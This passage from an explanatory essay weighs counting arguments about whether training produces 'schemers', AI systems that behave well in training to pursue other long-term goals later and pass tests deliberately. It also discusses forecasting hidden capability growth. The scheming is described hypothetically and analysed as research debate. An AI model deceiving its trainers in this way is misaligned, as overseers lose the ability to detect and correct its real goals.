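Another argument bases that probability on counting the goals a system could have. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out the reasoning in a report on scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to pursue some other goal later. A system that gets a high reward honestly needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because any of them would give it a reason to behave well in training. The conclusion is that there are "more" possible schemers than honest systems, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith himself preferred a looser version, that the possibility deserves real weight because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer.

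Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered the counting argument with a parody. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits. A rule picked at random from these would get about one new sum in 20,000 right. By the argument's logic, the network should fail on nearly every new problem, but real networks do learn to add.

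They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. But the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a classic puzzle. If we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a random straight line across the circle, how likely is the part of the line inside the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle?

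| How to pick the line | Probability |
|---|---|
| Choose two random points on the edge and join them | 1/3 |
| Choose a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Choose a random point inside the circle as the line's midpoint | 1/4 |

All three methods are "random", so the question has no answer until someone specifies which one to use. Counting an AI system's possible goals has the same problem unless we know how training selects among them.

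In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist argument that proteins can't have evolved because almost none of the possible sequences work. The creationist argument assumes a search that picks sequences at random, like spinning all the wheels of Arthur's lock at once. *Counting arguments in AI safety* makes a similar point about legs. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce something cleverer than a mouse would also produce legs, but natural selection has produced legs many times.

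### Counting programs instead

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the parody is wrong to count patterns of outputs as if each were equally likely. He argued that the count should be of weight settings, because training adjusts the weights and far more settings produce some patterns than others. He illustrated this with computer programs that fit points on a straight line.

Suppose every program is 100 bits long. If describing a line takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs draw the line. If a table of the points takes 60 bits, only 2^40 programs contain it. The programs with the table allow many more predictions for new points, but the programs that draw the line outnumber them by about a trillion to one. Based on this count, we should expect the learner to generalise.

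Hubinger thinks this kind of counting can still support concern about scheming, and Byrnes defended a similar view in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. Suppose a capable program has a 20-bit slot for its goal. If training leaves the slot to chance, it could hold any of about a million goals, and perhaps only one is the goal the developers wanted. A preference for simpler programs doesn't help, because "pursue whatever is in the slot" is a shorter instruction than one that also specifies what to put there.

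This argument depends on large assumptions. One is that the system is already capable enough to see that good behaviour in training serves whatever goal it has. Otherwise, a random goal would lead to poor behaviour, which training would correct. Byrnes accepts this condition and agrees that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming of that kind is ruled out for other reasons. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, which counts against it to some degree.

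The other assumption is that a system has a goal slot. Belrose and Pope doubt this, because a separate, general-purpose planner is an inefficient way to do well on particular tasks. They think a network is more likely to learn many habits that depend on the situation, which people will later describe as a goal. Even an explicit internal target might have little influence on what a system does. They imagine a hospital program that lists plans for an operation and chooses the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With a long enough list, it would pick a strange plan that happens to score well, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start plotting against lawyers.

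They concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much more confident than their criticism allows. If nobody knows how training leads to one goal rather than another, the probability could be low, but the failure of an argument for a high probability isn't evidence for a very low one. Their other reasons, such as a tendency of networks to learn outputs that change gradually, are too general to support a specific figure.

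The comparison with addition has another weakness. Engineers can detect a network that has memorised its examples by testing it on new ones, where it fails. A schemer would pass the same test because it would be trying to. Networks' success on new examples therefore shows that training doesn't pick rules at random, but we can't infer from it which goals lie behind equally good behaviour.

The counting argument requires random guessing to be a good predictor of the kind of network training produces. It doesn't require each training step to be blind, or the random initial weights to contain a schemer. A guided search would meet this condition if it produced each kind of network about as often as guessing would, so proof that training follows the gradient doesn't refute the argument.

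Hubinger said he would be happy to count actual settings of the weights, but thinks that nobody understands them well enough to do it. Belrose replied that a calculation using the real distribution of initial weights would no longer rely on indifference, and so wouldn't be a counting argument in her sense. They nearly agree on what evidence would be relevant. Existing measurements of volume cover small tasks, where guessing and gradient descent often gave different results, and none compared schemers with honest systems. For now, counting can show that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals, but it can't give a probability for any of them.

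### Could hidden progress give a warning?

If abilities grow before they appear in test scores, developers might be able to measure them early and prepare. The best evidence for this hidden growth comes from the small networks that learned sparse parity and modular addition.

The simplified parity network shows how a forecast could work and how it could fail. Suppose someone knows which weights to watch and records a value of 0.01 at the start and 0.02 at time 50. They want to predict when the weights will reach 1, which is about when accuracy starts to rise sharply.

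| Assumption about growth | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The same amount in each period | time 4,950 |
| Doubling in each period | time 332 |
| Growth at the rate u², as in the real network | time 99 |

All three forecasters have the same perfect measurements, but only the one who knows how the parts speed one another up gets the right answer. The other two would expect to have far more time than they do.

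Knowing what to measure is just as difficult. Nanda and colleagues found their progress measures by analyzing the network after training, too late to give any warning about it. They could use the same measures on a second network that learns the same method, but a new ability in a larger model may depend on parts that nobody has seen before.

The closest thing to a successful forecast on sizeable language models is the 2025 formula from Aoyama and colleagues that predicts when induction heads form. But it uses the batch size and the length of the passages, not a measurement of hidden progress, and it covers one circuit that researchers already understood. It also doesn't predict when the model will be able to do something useful with the heads.

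Other studies came closer to finding precursors. In 2026, Baherwani and colleagues found much of an ability already in place before it appeared, but they needed attention patterns from a later snapshot to reveal it, so they couldn't have used this method to predict the ability. Liu and colleagues saw abilities appear in a fairly consistent order, which could help developers roughly guess which ability comes next.

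Developers can already forecast some overall results without looking inside a model. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Individual abilities are harder to forecast, because chance can affect when they appear and whether they appear before training ends. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with different random seeds, and a forecast from small models could at best have given the odds that a run would succeed. Predicting whether a particular run would succeed would have required measuring that run during training.
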